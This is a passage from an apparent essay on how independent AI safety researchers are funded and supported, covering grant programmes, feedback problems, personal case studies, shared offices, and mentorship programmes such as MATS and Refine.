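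That successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $0.9 million of the LTFF's remaining money, while the old managers kept control of the other $2.8 million or so. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page, grants typically range from $10,000 to $150,000, and both individuals and organizations can apply at any time. The seed money would cover six grants at the top of that range or 90 at the bottom, so the fund will have to raise more to match the LTFF's busiest years. It has promised a first quarterly report before the end of 2026. Giving What We Can has not yet evaluated the fund, according to its *Effective Altruism Funds* page for donors.

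Lightcone Commons, the platform Habryka launched in 2026, is much larger. He expected donors to give away $15 million to $25 million in the first round, with another round about every three months. Applicants say what they are working on, how they would use the money and who is involved, and give some logistical details. They can keep editing their answers after they apply.

Evaluators then rank projects in the order they would fund them, and donors decide which evaluators to follow and how closely. If two donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, donors with $6 million and $3 million to give would pay $60,000 and $30,000 towards a $90,000 grant. Nobody can veto anyone else's choice, so a researcher with an unusual agenda needs only one evaluator who believes in it and is followed by donors with enough money. Evaluators can also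 recommend people who never applied, which helps researchers they already know. Habryka and Parikh were evaluators in the first round, so some of the judgement behind the LTFF's grants has carried over.

Applicants may wait longer than they did at the LTFF. Those who applied by 23 August 2026 could expect an answer around 23 October and the money within another month. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who was also an evaluator, expected the second round to finish in January 2027. To speed this up, donors can give people they choose a budget to spend on their own judgement. Habryka hopes that most successful applicants will eventually get at least part of their money this way within a week or two.

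The platform provides fiscal sponsorship to individuals whose work counts as charitable, meaning that an existing charity handles the money for them. Location can still rule people out. Habryka warned that sending money to Russia or India was close to impossible. When a researcher in India suggested a contract for services instead of a grant, Habryka agreed that this might be much easier and said he would look into it. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* page still had the warning in November.

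Several other funders make grants sized for individuals. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, began making fast grants in 2026 and had given out about $400,000 when it announced plans to increase that tenfold. Manifund gives budgets to "regrantors", who choose projects on their own and explain their reasons publicly. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* page counts 331 of these grants, worth $5.1 million, or about $15,000 each on average. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* programme offers money, computing power and office space, but gives priority to people who want to work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin.

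### Lone researchers or new organizations

Most of these funders accept applications from individuals, but that doesn't show how much money individuals get. Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder in the field, usually finds projects through its own research rather than applications. It made 226 public AI safety grants in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million, so very little of its money can have gone to people living on a six-month stipend. By comparison, Manifund's 234 grants that year averaged about $26,000, and the LTFF's 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023 averaged about $37,000.

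Small grants take a lot of staff time relative to the money they give away. CEA once ran a small-grants programme that gave away about £600 per hour of staff time, and it estimated that Open Philanthropy gave away about £20,000 per hour. Lightcone Commons doesn't remove this problem. Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, so directing $2 million earns them $40,000 whether it goes to five organizations or fifty individuals, even though the fifty would take far longer to assess.

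EA Funds gives the shortage of organizations as a main reason to donate to its new fund. The fund still supports individuals and training, but it looks for projects that are just getting off the ground. A researcher who is six years into their own agenda and needs another two years of living costs doesn't fit that description well.

According to Lightcone Commons, the funders had settled its first round by mid-November. Alexander wrote in *Anima, Bicameral* that two organizations had stood out in that round from "the usual protest groups and think tanks". The remark suggests that organizations were prominent, though he made it in passing and wasn't counting grants. One of the two was Bicameral Labs, which Hoel had set up to pursue his idea about consciousness. It is built around one person's agenda, but a funder that wants more organizations can support it more easily than it could support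 a stipend for Hoel.

A funder looking for founders will favour people who want to hire early, who are also the most likely to end up heading a group. A researcher like Kosoy, whose agenda doesn't require hiring, would probably do better today with a Manifund regrantor, or with a Lightcone Commons evaluator who already admires her work.

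## Working without a supervisor, and how the work stalls

After paying a grant, the LTFF might not look closely at the research again until the grantee asked for a renewal. An employer would have judged the work throughout, but a grantee had to get that judgement from somewhere else or do without it.

### Four kinds of feedback

Managers and colleagues give an employed researcher feedback on at least four things, often without being asked: the choice of problem, specific ideas, how the researcher's skills are developing, and whether a project should continue. Someone working alone needs a substitute for each, and the usual substitutes are fairly poor.

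In most research groups, a senior person picks the problem or at least vetoes bad choices. A lone researcher has to choose using published agendas and their own judgement. In the comments on *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, an independent researcher suggested testing that judgement by skimming several agendas and the first pages of the papers they mention, then trying to say which approach looks most promising and which you could contribute to most. If they all look the same to you, he wrote, you are probably not cut out for this. The test is quick, but it only checks whether someone has opinions about research, so a person with poor judgement could pass it.

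An independent researcher can work on a badly chosen problem for a long time without noticing, because they can still finish drafts and hit their own milestones when nobody needs the result. Daniel Eth, in an LTFF payout report quoted on the discussion page *Independent research*, thought the largest pitfall for long-term independent researchers was that their work could drift away from what the field cares about and end up with negligible value.

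Normally, a colleague spots the flaw in an idea within a day or two. A researcher working alone can run an experiment, message someone, or post the idea and wait. Steven Byrnes, who took up alignment as a hobby in March 2019, described in a comment on Wentworth's post how slow this can be. He blogged about some original ideas that turned out to be bad, then blogged about different ones in his spare time for about a year before applying to the LTFF. The LTFF rejected him but told him exactly what was missing. Someone passed his application around, and another funder offered him a grant a few months later. Byrnes had a full-time job throughout, so his bad first ideas didn't threaten his income. Someone on a six-month grant might have spent all of it on those ideas.

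Independent researchers find it even harder to judge their own skill. A manager can compare a researcher's code and drafts with what a competent colleague would have produced. Without a manager, researchers can test themselves through courses with exercises, tutors, attempts to replicate published results, and job applications. One researcher in London had spent nine months building skills and then a few months working independently, and had narrowly missed getting jobs at local organizations. He found it hard to improve at research without more experienced people commenting on his work. Job rejections help little because employers rarely explain them. Without better information, people can't tell which gaps in their knowledge matter, so they tend to keep studying.

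Employees have less freedom over when to stop a project than over any other decision, and this may be where having less freedom helps them most. A manager can cancel a project that its author still loves. The nearest equivalent for a grantee is running out of money, which happens on a date unrelated to how the project is going. The London researcher also said that ideas developed so slowly that it was hard to know whether to stick with one or try another. People can err either way, by spending a year on something hopeless or by switching every few weeks and never getting far enough to learn anything.

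### Why conceptual research is harder to check

An experiment can partly replace a critic. A researcher who believes that a language model uses some internal feature to detect sarcasm can suppress the feature and see whether the model gets worse at detecting sarcasm, without anyone's permission or attention. A conceptual argument has no such test. Someone has to look for flaws by reading it, and in a field without shared frames the reader first has to learn how the author sets up the problem. This takes hours, and the reader may then decide that the setup was the mistake.

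A year after Wentworth's post appeared, a reviewer described independent conceptual work as the least established path into the field. The reviewer said that empirical work was more straightforward to learn and that people in organizations had colleagues and managers. Another commenter said he knew of prominent researchers in another field who stayed out of AI safety because they found it hard to measure progress or develop intuitions about what works.

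The two kinds of research differ in degree, though. An experiment can show that a result holds, but not that it matters. The disagreement over the LTFF's independent sparse autoencoder researchers was ultimately about how valuable their results were to other people, even though their work was empirical.

Some people defend working alone. In one online exchange, a researcher argued that no other field lets junior people work without structure or supervision, and someone replied that Einstein had his miracle year in exactly those conditions. The second person thought that independent work is probably easier in a field without a settled paradigm, but accepted that most people who try it will produce nothing useful. However, Einstein worked alone in a mature science, where other physicists shared enough of his methods to check his papers and could test his account of Brownian motion (the jittering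 of tiny particles in a fluid) in a laboratory. An immature field may well gain more from lone researchers as a group, but each of them will have more trouble finding out whether their work is any good.

### What silence on a forum means

Alignment researchers can seek feedback on forums built for the purpose, but the people who most need criticism are the least likely to get it. Wentworth explains that experienced researchers skip most unpromising posts because there are too many to read and explaining what is wrong with one takes a lot of work.

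Silence is also weak evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that experienced readers comment on 20% of good posts and 5% of bad ones. A post then gets no such comment 80% of the time if it is good and 95% of the time if it is bad. An author who thought the odds were even should now put the chance that the post is bad at

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.80} \approx 54\%$$

An author learns almost nothing about the quality of their work from one post that gets no response. Five in a row would raise the probability that the work is bad to about 70%, if all five posts are equally good or bad and each has an independent chance of being noticed. In practice the same few people skip all five for the same reason, so even 70% is probably too high. Writing five posts could easily take a whole grant.

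The 50-year-old commenter offered another explanation for silence. He said that people could see LessWrong and the Alignment Forum (a related site for alignment research) as open to every new idea, or as a place where researchers with particular tastes in problems and styles meet, and he thought both views were about equally valid. A good idea in an unfamiliar style might therefore attract no interest, and he advised newcomers not to tie their self-worth to how the forum responds.

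Wentworth says that asking a particular person directly works much better. This makes sense, because the person doesn't have to find the post among hundreds of others, and a polite message is a bit harder to ignore than a title. But there are few senior researchers, and they would presumably be less willing to answer if every grantee wrote to them weekly.

Eth recommended sharing more intermediate work when writing about a grantee whose research he rated highly. She had already shown some unfinished work to senior researchers, but he thought her research got less attention than it deserved because independent researchers have no organization to circulate their work. Sharing intermediate work can also bring in criticism before someone has spent months on a mistake. For someone whose work may not be good yet, a page of rough reasoning sent to two people who know the subject is probably a better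 use of time than a polished post.

### Three people who tried it

Richard Möhn's *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) recounts his four-year attempt to become an alignment researcher. He lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan, and had a bachelor's degree in computer science. From April 2016 to March 2017 he lived off his savings as a research student at the local university and experimented with interrupting AI systems that learn by trial and error. He also spent much of that year looking for a job or internship at an alignment organization. Over the next two years he worked part-time and wrote software, partly in the hope that one of these organizations would hire him, but none did.

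Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, then funded Möhn for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn had decided he needed $5,000 a month, so the total was presumably around $45,000. He first built a program based on one of Christiano's ideas. Later he wrote up 23 possible research projects, chose one, studied the basics of machine learning for the third time, and ran experiments. His results weren't good enough to persuade Christiano to continue the funding. Möhn applied to the LTFF and another fund, but both rejected him, and in March 2020 he announced that he was leaving.

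At about the same time, he got one encouraging response from AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams work on research projects. It accepted him for its 2020 session in Toronto and chose his proposal for one of the teams, but he couldn't find the money to support himself while it ran. The camp and the funds were deciding different things, so they didn't necessarily disagree about him. Still, he had little more than these responses to help him decide whether to give up after four years.

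His explanation of what went wrong kept changing. In March 2020 he listed weak results, too few relationships with people who could vouch for him, gaps in mathematics and machine learning, and a habit of "dawdling" that he had noticed only at the end of 2019. Two weeks later he added that his biggest strategic mistake was probably trying to produce results and get hired from the start, when he should have spent 2016 to 2018 studying. In December he doubted that too, and thought that perhaps doing projects was fine, but he should have stayed in one area so that each project built on the last. He also thought programming language theory, which already interested him, might have been a better choice than machine learning, which had seemed more relevant. An experienced supervisor might have raised any of these points in 2017.

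Möhn tried to build some of what he lacked. He started a calendar of alignment events in August 2019, after missing the best ones, and began organizing a remote writing group in October. By then he had only a few months of funding left.

He went on to work as a software developer at Spark Wave, and in late 2020 he coordinated applications for a later AI Safety Camp. He has since returned to the field, though not to research, and now works in operations at Ashgro, which handles accounting, grants and HR for AI safety projects. His farewell post may explain the choice. He said that he knew whether the software he wrote worked, but when he did research he always doubted that his work was useful.

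Bart Bussmann made a much shorter attempt in 2023, when the LTFF paid for a two-month trial that he used to find out whether independent research suited him. He moved through several subfields, picked an open problem in each, worked on it for a week or two, and tracked how hopeful he felt and how much progress he made. He loved the freedom and found the work hard. Nobody told him what to do, whether he had done enough for the day, or whether he could take a holiday without feeling guilty. He worked at home for the first month. In the second he had a desk in a shared office, which made a big difference.

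Halfway through, he applied to Lightspeed Grants for money to continue, but it turned him down. He signed up to deliver food so he could pay the rent while he looked for another grant. From what was known that month, his attempt looked much like Möhn's.

Bussmann has since worked full-time on interpretability, which he first tried at a hackathon run by Apart Research, an AI safety organization. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists four publications by him from 2024 and 2025, two of them as first author. He wrote all four with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who mentors in the MATS programme. One of them, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025), addresses a problem with sparse autoencoders, which extract a list of concepts from a language model. As the list gets longer, broad concepts tend to break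 up into narrow ones. The paper's method trains several nested lists at once and requires each shorter list to reconstruct the model's activations without the rest, which keeps the broad concepts intact. The MATS page for the paper names Bussmann as a fellow, so he had the support of a mentor programme for this work.

Jay Bailey applied to the LTFF in 2022 for a grant to study rather than do research. He was a software engineer with three and a half years of experience and almost no background in machine learning. After days of agonizing about how much to ask for, he gave the fund three figures: 50%, 75% and 100% of his contractor earnings. It paid 75%, plus a budget for tutoring and computing. He had planned on about 25 hours of concentrated work a week and managed about 20. Most weeks he felt he was getting little done, but after five months he had a place in MATS.

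He had also found ways to get feedback on his skills. AI Safety Support, an organization that helped people enter the field, worked on his study plan with him, and he asked people at the labs where he hoped to work to comment on it. They told him he could skip many of the prerequisites. He had wrongly assumed that he needed a full course in linear algebra before touching PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. Tutors then helped him learn the parts he did need faster. This was probably the easiest fix in any of the three accounts, since a few conversations saved him months of study.

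Bailey lacked feedback on which problem to choose. In the sequel, *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, he says that he had aimed to get into MATS when he should have aimed to do good research in a particular subfield. He applied to any mentor who might take him, wasn't very excited by the work, and spent some of his time there on mathematics, where he couldn't match people who had competed in the international olympiad. He then decided to move into interpretability and applied to MATS again. The application included a two-week research sprint with a partner, who did most of the work in the first week and then suggested that they continue separately. Bailey gave up after a couple of days on his own. He realized that he wasn't suited to this kind of research, but he had already accepted six months of funding to do it.

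Bailey's collaborator on the funded project, Joseph Bloom, was a much better interpretability researcher, so Bailey made himself useful by taking on the engineering tasks that Bloom kept putting off. Near the end of 2023, Bailey applied for jobs testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, and the British government's AI task force hired him. He spent eighteen months at the task force, which became UK AISI, and is now head of technology and standards at Arcadia Impact, where he works on a public collection of tests for AI models.

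All three still work in or around AI safety, although none of them clearly leads a research agenda. They aren't a representative sample, because people who write frankly about their failures and keep their profiles up to date are easy to trace. Bailey published his account partly because readers mostly see the successes. Still, none of the three recovered by working alone for longer. Bussmann found a mentor, Bailey found a partner and then an employer, and Möhn took a job.

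### Should funders have hesitated?

In 2021 the LTFF's managers argued with a critic about whether to be wary of funding independent researchers. The critic had read some of the managers' comments as sceptical of such work, and pointed out that Sempere's review had found individual grantees doing better than organizations. The critic suggested that the managers might be confusing grants they didn't like with grants that weren't good.

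Habryka denied being sceptical of independent research in general. He knew of almost no other funder that had supported as many independent researchers, and he expected many great things from their work. But he thought independent research was a trap for certain people, one that would waste their abilities and might give them some pretty bad experiences, and that this was a reason to consider each grant carefully. Another participant also defended the fund, saying that he thought its highest-rated grant ever was for independent research, and that the managers only wanted to avoid funding people who would do much better in an organization.

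The critic replied that the data didn't justify even this much hesitation about funding independent researchers. A doctorate could also waste people's abilities and make them miserable, and it lasted five to ten times as long, so the critic argued that the fund should be five to ten times as hesitant about graduate students. The critic added that applicants knew their own psychology and options far better than a busy grantmaker did.

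The fund's side replied that it was already more hesitant to recommend graduate school, and that it funded far fewer people for that than for independent research. It also objected to multiplying by the full length of a doctorate, because many people leave when it doesn't suit them. The critic accepted this point. If an unsuited student had a one in three chance of leaving at the end of each year of a six-year programme, they would spend about 2.7 years there on average, which is nearly three times as long as a one-year grant rather than six times.

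An unproductive year of working alone can hurt a researcher's job prospects, in addition to the time lost. In a later discussion, a researcher at an AI safety nonprofit noted that even a mediocre PhD gives you a title for your CV, while a couple of years of independent research without much output will not look great to an employer.

Sempere's numbers don't prove the critic right. His sample was small and included only people the managers had approved. If individuals did well after a careful assessment, the care may be part of the reason, so their success doesn't show it was unnecessary. Sempere also didn't try to measure how much a failed grant harmed the grantee.

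Bailey's experience counts against both the view that applicants know best and the view that funders do. He knew far more about himself than any grantmaker did, yet he still took six months of funding for work that didn't suit him, and his funder didn't see the problem either. He found out by trying the work for two weeks next to somebody who was good at it. That favours short trials that are easy to leave over either more cautious managers or more trust in applicants.

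The critic ended up proposing that funders tell grantees they can quit at any time and return the rest of the money. A manager thought the fund had done so a few times but wasn't sure. It seems worth doing every time, since it is easy to say. Bailey had worked out a similar arrangement for his first grant. He stopped counting his time against it while MATS was paying him, and planned to make up the missing weeks afterwards or repay the money if a better opportunity came first.

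### What AI agents can do for a lone researcher

AI agents can now take over much of the engineering. In early discussions of independent work, one researcher complained that he had to write all the routine code for his experiments himself and had nobody to point out his mistakes. An agent can write that code and catch many ordinary errors in a draft or an analysis.

How much a coding agent helps depends on how much of the researcher's time went to coding. Bussmann found in 2023 that coding and running experiments took less time than he expected, while deciding on the next step and writing up the results took much longer. If coding is 30% of a project and an agent makes it ten times as fast, the project takes 73% as long as before. Almost all of the remaining time goes to decisions that a supervisor would have helped with.

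Suppose an agent does all the engineering for a project and writes up a result that an expert would dismiss as unimportant. In a research group, a senior colleague would probably say so within days, but a lone researcher might find out only when a funder declined to renew the grant.

With AI agents, a grantee could produce ten experiments in the time that one used to take, each with tidy code and a plausible write-up, and have no better idea which of them matters. In *Simon Lermen's Shortform*, the AI safety researcher Simon Lermen complains that safety researchers across the field read the foundational writers less than they used to, even though he thinks the philosophy of research matters more now that AI systems can do much of the implementation.

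Agents may also prevent others from recovering the way Bailey did. He was useful to Bloom because he cleared a backlog of small engineering tasks, and an agent could probably do most of those now. Someone with his background would need to offer a partner something else.

### Signs of stalling, and a date for stopping

Stalling means working on for months without output that others use, or without learning whether the work is any good. Some signs from these accounts are more reliable than a general feeling of slowness, which Bailey had during five months that went well:

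- The researcher can't name a person or group who would do anything differently if the project succeeded.
- Each new project is in a new area, so the researcher keeps starting again from the basics.
- Three or four people have received a direct request for comments on a specific piece of work, and none has found anything in it to build on or argue with.
- In a collaboration, the other person is doing nearly all of the thinking.
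- Most of the week goes on preparing for research, and the list of things to learn first is getting longer.

A researcher who sees two or three of these signs still has to decide what to stop, and often it should be only the project. In *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, BorisTheBrave (2025) describes several small projects from a sabbatical spent learning AI safety. Some led to useful output, while he dropped others quickly and then published what he had found, most of it negative. Writing up a failure takes a few days and lets other people judge whether the idea was bad or only the attempt.

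Bailey had a loose rule for leaving the field. He would go if he couldn't get a job and failed twice to get funding. The rule is useful because he set it before he needed it and it relies on other people's judgement, but its outcome also depends on how much money funders have. A good applicant with a 60% chance of success on each application will be rejected twice in a row 16% of the time. If money is short and the chance falls to 30%, that rises to 49%. Möhn met both of Bailey's conditions when he left. Byrnes and Bussmann were each rejected once before their prospects improved, so a rule of leaving after one rejection would have removed both of them.

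Bailey's rule also doesn't include a date. A reader with three years of savings asked Wentworth whether eight weeks would be enough to find out if he was suited to alignment research. Wentworth thought eight weeks was on the short side for doing anything at all, and that 12 to 16 would be more appropriate. He added that the reader should write up his process more than his results, because this would make a funder less likely to turn him down by mistake.

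This fits quite well into a six-month grant. If the grant starts on 1 January 2027, then by 26 March, after 12 weeks, the grantee sends four named researchers a short account of the problem, the reasoning and the results so far, and asks each whether the work is worth continuing. On 23 April, after 16 weeks, the grantee decides whether to go on. If at least one of the four would use the work or wants to see the next step, the grantee applies for a renewal, which they would need to do by the end of April anyway. If not, they stop the project, write up what they learned, and spend the remaining two months looking for a mentor, a collaborator or a job.

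Four weeks gives busy people time to reply and the grantee time to send a reminder. If nobody answers, that is only weak evidence about the research, as it is when a forum post gets no replies. But it leaves the grantee with no source of feedback, and another six months alone would probably not change that. The grantee should write the rule down in the first week and give a copy to a friend, because by April another experiment will seem worth waiting for.

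## Offices, mentors and programmes that stand in for an employer

Bussmann, Bailey and Möhn all looked for desks, mentors or colleagues, which employees get without asking. Several organizations now offer these to people on grants. Most of this support seems to help people get work done, but there is much less evidence that it helps them develop their own agendas.

### Shared offices

Besides a desk, a shared office mainly offers quick criticism of specific ideas. *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, by Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, gives the example of finding someone to spend ten minutes attacking your latest interpretability idea. LISA's centre opened in September 2023 and houses independent researchers alongside small organizations and training programmes. Residents get meals, talks and help with visas. Long-term residents pay rates that depend on their circumstances,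 and LISA invites people who can't pay to get in touch anyway. LISA also planned research fellowships, in which fellows would meet a research director every two weeks and report on progress every three months. This supervision would be closer to a manager's judgement on whether a project should continue, which officemates have little reason to offer.

Offices are expensive. Lightcone, the organization Habryka runs, had one in Berkeley from August 2021 to March 2023, and 500 to 600 people used it, including guests and people who came to parties. Rent was about $70,000 a month, food and drink $35,000, and contractors $5,000. Staff time added perhaps $75,000 a year, for a total of roughly $1.4 million, enough to pay 23 researchers $60,000 each. In London, LISA has received three grants totalling about $3.2 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025), but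 two were for general support and may have paid for more than the office. Mox, a coworking space in San Francisco, set out to raise $450,000 for 2026.

FAR Labs, a coworking space in Berkeley, aims to cover its costs from members' fees. It belongs to FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that Gleave co-founded. When FAR Labs first invited applications from the public, it had about 30 members, mostly from four organizations, and ran at cost or a slight loss, according to *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*. It gave organizations priority and had room for perhaps a handful of new independent members. FAR.AI's *Programs* page now offers visitors up to four weeks free, which is long enough for a grant-funded researcher to show unfinished work to several people.

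The evidence on whether offices work is mixed. Lightcone closed its office mainly because Habryka had lost confidence in the wider community it served, especially after FTX collapsed, so the closure is weak evidence about offices in general. More relevantly, his colleague Ben Pace thought that people in the office had invested little in each other, and that few new projects had come out of collaborations there, except between people who already had a long history together. Exceptions to the lack of investment included a series of exercises that Wentworth ran and the teams working on shard theory, one of Turner's interests. Both men already had research directions, so the office may have helped people who arrived with an agenda more than people who hoped to find one.

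Habryka also worried about conformity. He had given in to strong social pressure to keep out interesting but slightly awkward people, which he thought was probably a terrible mistake. Many alignment researchers had told him that they thought more clearly after leaving Berkeley or distancing themselves from the community there, though he didn't know whether their output reflected this. For someone with an unusual agenda, these drawbacks could outweigh the benefit of quick criticism.

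Offices may be more useful for hiring. Rumbelow's interpretability organization, Leap Labs, grew out of the LTFF's seed grant. She says in LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations* that she met its first full-time research hire at LISA. However, she sat on LISA's advisory board, and LISA picked the testimonials. Fox and colleagues state that individuals working alone are less productive, but they give no data.

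MATS runs a four-month extension for scholars who want to finish research they began in its main programme. In 2024, 45% of the 36 scholars in the extension worked from LISA, 11% from FAR Labs and 45% remotely. Some scholars felt isolated or missed the energy of the main programme. MATS could have compared what office and remote scholars produced, but didn't. The results would have been hard to interpret, since the remote scholars had mostly stayed away because of visas or personal circumstances, which could also have affected their work. One incident suggests that contact with peers can save time. Some new scholars were extending the research of an earlier scholar they hadn't met, and MATS thought an early introduction could have saved them several weeks.

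### Mentors, research managers and computing power

A mentor can steer a newcomer away from a bad problem before they spend months on it. The main drawback is the time it takes from the mentor. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and concluded that a shortage of senior people who could supervise others was a major limit on the growth of technical organizations. Each supervisor can take on only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops.

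A place with a mentor is hard to get. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026 and about 120, or roughly 5%, got offers, according to the programme's analysis of its own selection process (MATS, 2026). By comparison, the LTFF approved 37% of its applications in 2022 and early 2023. Depending on the cohort, the information in MATS applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of participants, so MATS probably turns away many people who would have done just as well as those it accepts.

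The MATS programme lasts 12 weeks. It gives each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, and also covers housing, meals and travel. Several of the people MATS interviewed said that three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision, and they wanted more time to assess candidates. If they are right, a good reference from a three-month mentor is weak evidence that someone could lead an agenda.

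MATS also gives fellows a research manager, who meets them regularly to plan the project, keep it moving and talk through problems. Researchers working alone most lack this help when they have to decide whether to continue. Fellows found research managers more useful in the 2024 extension than in the main programme, largely because their mentors were less involved and they had to work more independently. But some junior fellows had rarely worked with a manager and didn't know what to ask for.

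MATS asked its summer 2023 scholars how much, in dollars, they valued an earlier version of this service, called Scholar Support. The mean answer was $3,705 and the median was $750, so a small number of people got most of the value. Scholars who used the service spent an average of 3.4 hours in meetings, and the average scholar reported gaining 22 productive hours over the summer.

In 2024 MATS had two full-time research managers for the extension. If each cost $120,000 a year to employ, four months of their time would come to about $2,200 for each of the 36 scholars. That is well below the mean value from 2023 but about three times the median. A funder providing research managers for its grantees would probably do best to offer everyone a first meeting, then spend most of the managers' time on the few who turned out to need it.

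Computing power lets empirical researchers run experiments, which can partly replace a critic's judgement. Conceptual researchers need much less of it. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much an extra $12,000 of computing improves an independent researcher's work. Funding also can't give independent researchers access to some kinds of work. MATS reported that the engineering needed to build safety measures into a commercial model without making it worse at other tasks can be studied only inside the leading AI companies.

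### What people with mentors did next

MATS followed up with its 2024 extension scholars about five months after they finished, and 18 replied. Six were doing independent research, four were working on PhDs, and three had no paid position. One had co-founded an organization, Decode Research. When MATS had asked earlier about career plans, almost all who answered hoped to join an existing safety organization, but good mentoring hadn't removed the shortage of jobs. For many of the six, independent research was therefore probably a way to keep going until a job came up, as Gleave had predicted in 2020.

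About three-quarters of these scholars published their results in some form, including blog posts and code. MATS says in one place that 57% of all the scholars had a peer-reviewed paper, and in another that 57% of those who published did, which would be about 43% of all the scholars.

MATS also surveyed its alumni more widely in 2024 and received 72 replies, from 46% of the people in its first four programmes. Because the other 54% didn't reply, the results leave a wide range of possible outcomes. If 80% of respondents were working on alignment, for example, the share among all alumni of those programmes could be anywhere from 37% to 91%. The extremes are unlikely, but people with good news are more likely to answer a survey about their careers.

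The next survey, from the third quarter of 2025, received 123 replies. MATS published results by cohort for 106 of the respondents. When the cohorts are combined, about 64% had published something since the programme and 46% had received funding. The employment figures are hard to believe, because 95% of respondents are listed at AI safety organizations and 81% at leading AI companies. Those can't both be figures for current jobs unless most people are counted twice. MATS's own summary of the data gives 50 to 80% or more at safety organizations.

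The summary also contradicts the data on what alumni gained. It ranks professional connections and a stronger CV above direct skill development, but respondents mentioned better research or technical skills most often (32 times), followed by a stronger CV (30) and connections (24). MATS treats the survey as an upper bound on the programme's impact.

In a recent call for applicants, MATS says that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and 10% have co-founded AI safety startups that are still active. Alumni founded organizations including Apollo Research and Timaeus. The 10% is probably the closest published figure to a leadership rate for people who had mentors, but a co-founder may run operations rather than set the research agenda, and a researcher whose ideas others build on may never start an organization.

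One leader among the nine 2019 LTFF grantees would imply a rate between 2% and 43%. The MATS figure is well inside that range, so it is no evidence that people with mentors lead more or less often than people without them.

### Refine, an incubator for new agendas

In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), Adam Shimi argued that newcomers who learn the field from an established researcher also absorb that researcher's way of seeing the problem, and then struggle to explore a very different approach. He described MATS as an accelerated PhD, good for adding people to existing agendas. But newcomers who started alone got almost no feedback, and many wrongly believed they had to master mathematics, philosophy or machine learning first.

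Refine was Shimi's attempt to give people feedback without giving them an agenda. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for it. Conjecture, the AI safety company where he worked, hosted it from August to October 2022, first in France and then in London. Participants got a stipend, travel and housing. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how to think about alignment, then ten weeks developing ideas.

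In those ten weeks, a participant would work on an idea and then discuss its assumptions, interesting parts and limits with Shimi. If they saw no good way to take it further, the participant wrote it up and started on something else. Otherwise, the participant pursued the questions the discussion had raised. Shimi called himself a generalist mentor, someone who could see the value and the problems in almost any approach and had none of his own to promote. Five established researchers, including Byrnes, Kosoy and Wentworth, agreed to judge the work of at least some participants.

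The five participants were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. A few weeks after the programme ended, Shimi wrote in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* that it scored 0 out of 5 by his original measure. The goal had been to produce conceptual researchers with their own, radically different agendas. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was still working out an agenda, one had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and one felt they needed to learn more before working on alignment directly.

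He thought he had not pushed hard enough for that goal at each stage. He had advertised on effective altruism and rationalist websites and chat groups, which drew similar applicants rather than, say, linguists or sociologists. He thought he should have required four traits: wanting to start on conceptual alignment immediately, coping with the emotional and material difficulties of independent work, generating ideas, and being able to make mistakes and learn from them. Most participants did well on these overall, but each was weaker on at least one. He also thought the programme should have started with a tour of existing research, more exercises, and an early effort to find holes in models of the problem, which would have made his later feedback much more useful.

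Shimi was happy with much of the rest. Several alignment researchers told him that participants understood the problem deeply by the end, though he also heard negative feedback, and some participants had arrived with experience in the field. The participants became more productive, met many researchers, and published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. In the leaving survey, they all said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Shimi expected most or all of them to make relevant contributions.

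He still decided not to run Refine again. MATS was growing, and he had come to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions. He thought this left the hard question of what would actually solve alignment to the next generation, and he preferred to work on that question directly. The end of Refine therefore reflects his own priorities as well as its results.

In a later discussion, a commenter thought Shimi had been a bit harsh. The commenter expected very few people to find a genuinely new direction even if a programme did everything right, and thought the most common kind of success would be a variation on an existing approach. Another participant suggested asking established researchers whether each person was well on the way to a promising new direction. They agreed that three months was clearly too short. The first commenter added that a much longer programme would demand a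 lot of its organisers, because it could easily leave people less productive than they would be elsewhere.

The numbers support the commenter. If each participant had the same chance $p$ of developing a radically new agenda, the chance of five failures would be $(1-p)^5$. The highest rate that would still produce five failures at least 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/5} \approx 45\%$$

A programme with a one in 20 success rate might be excellent for this goal, but it would produce no successes among five participants 77% of the time. Shimi would have needed 29 participants without a success to rule out a rate above 10% with 95% confidence. He also scored the programme within weeks, while even Wentworth took about a year to get from quitting his job to his first grant.

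At least one participant, Leake, did go on to found an organization. It is called Orthogonal and works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals and decisions are in any agent. In *Orthogonal*, the post announcing it, she described herself as an LTFF-funded researcher. Under the rule set out earlier for the 2019 grantees, she would count as a leader if she directed at least two other researchers. Shimi might still score her as a failure, because his measure requires much more originality than leading an agenda does, and agent foundations was an established area long before Refine.

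### AFFINE and teaching among peers

AFFINE, a newer programme for conceptual research, took Shimi's worry about mentors further. In 2026 it held a month-long seminar for thirty people, most with a scientific or technical background. Like Wentworth, its organizers think the field still lacks the right frames. Funding and status go to work that others can easily assess, and most training programmes expect results within months, so newcomers adopt an existing frame early and do tidy work within it. The organizers also expect AI systems to keep improving fastest on well-specified problems, which would make people who can find the right questions more valuable.

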